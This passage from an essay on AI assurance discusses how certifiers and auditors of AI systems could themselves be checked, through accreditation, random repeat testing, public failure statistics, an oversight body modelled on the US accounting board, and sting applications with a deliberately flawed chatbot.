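Accreditation is the usual way to check certifiers, and work to adapt it to AI has begun. The International Accreditation Forum has joined a consortium on AI founded by the certification industry's trade body and Britain's national accreditation service. But accreditation mainly shows that an organisation is able to do good work. Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees and passed regular recertification, yet many made up their pollution readings.

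Repeat tests by a second organisation come closer to checking the work itself. Suppose the certifier has kept Marlow's 600 answers, and the second organisation re-marks a random 120 of them. If the certifier has hidden 21 wrong answers, the second organisation has about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the certifier has hidden only five, the chance is about 67 per cent. At five minutes an answer, the check takes ten hours.

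The second organisation should also write some questions of its own, because marking the same answers again would not reveal whether the certifier had chosen easy ones. The bank would have to keep the tested version of Marlow available for a while so that the second organisation could put its questions to it. This would give testers of AI an advantage over the colleges in Gujarat, which measured a factory's smoke days after the auditor had left and couldn't know exactly what it had been like during the audit.

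Publishing the results of such checks would let buyers compare certifiers. Energy Star already lists disqualified products on a public page, according to its *Verification Testing*. The most useful figure would be how many of a certifier's approved products fail a repeat test. If 2 of 40 fail for one certifier and 12 of 40 for another, buyers have a good reason to prefer the first. The number of certificates withdrawn is a worse guide, because a certifier that never looks for faults won't withdraw any.

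Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, charities, investors and insurers to pay for regular public reports on auditors. The reports would cover whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Because public embarrassment has limits, they also propose an overseer with the authority to punish bad auditors.

The proposed body is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere. The board sets standards for the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges, inspects their work and can bar them from auditing those companies. The AI version would be a non-profit so that it could pay staff more than the government does, but the government would approve its standards. It could hire a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access as the first. Many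 of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to keep it from serving those it oversees.

The American overseer has not removed the original conflict of interest, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but that the reform did not include this. An AI overseer could use inspections to correct some of the leniency this conflict causes, but it would have less to correct if someone other than the companies assigned the auditors.

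It could also copy GAO's investigators by building a debt chatbot that gets 15 per cent of common questions wrong, inventing a company to own it, and applying to every certifier for a certificate that allows only 6 per cent. In a fair test of 600 questions, the chatbot would get about 90 wrong and have practically zero chance of passing, so any certifier that approved it would need to explain why.
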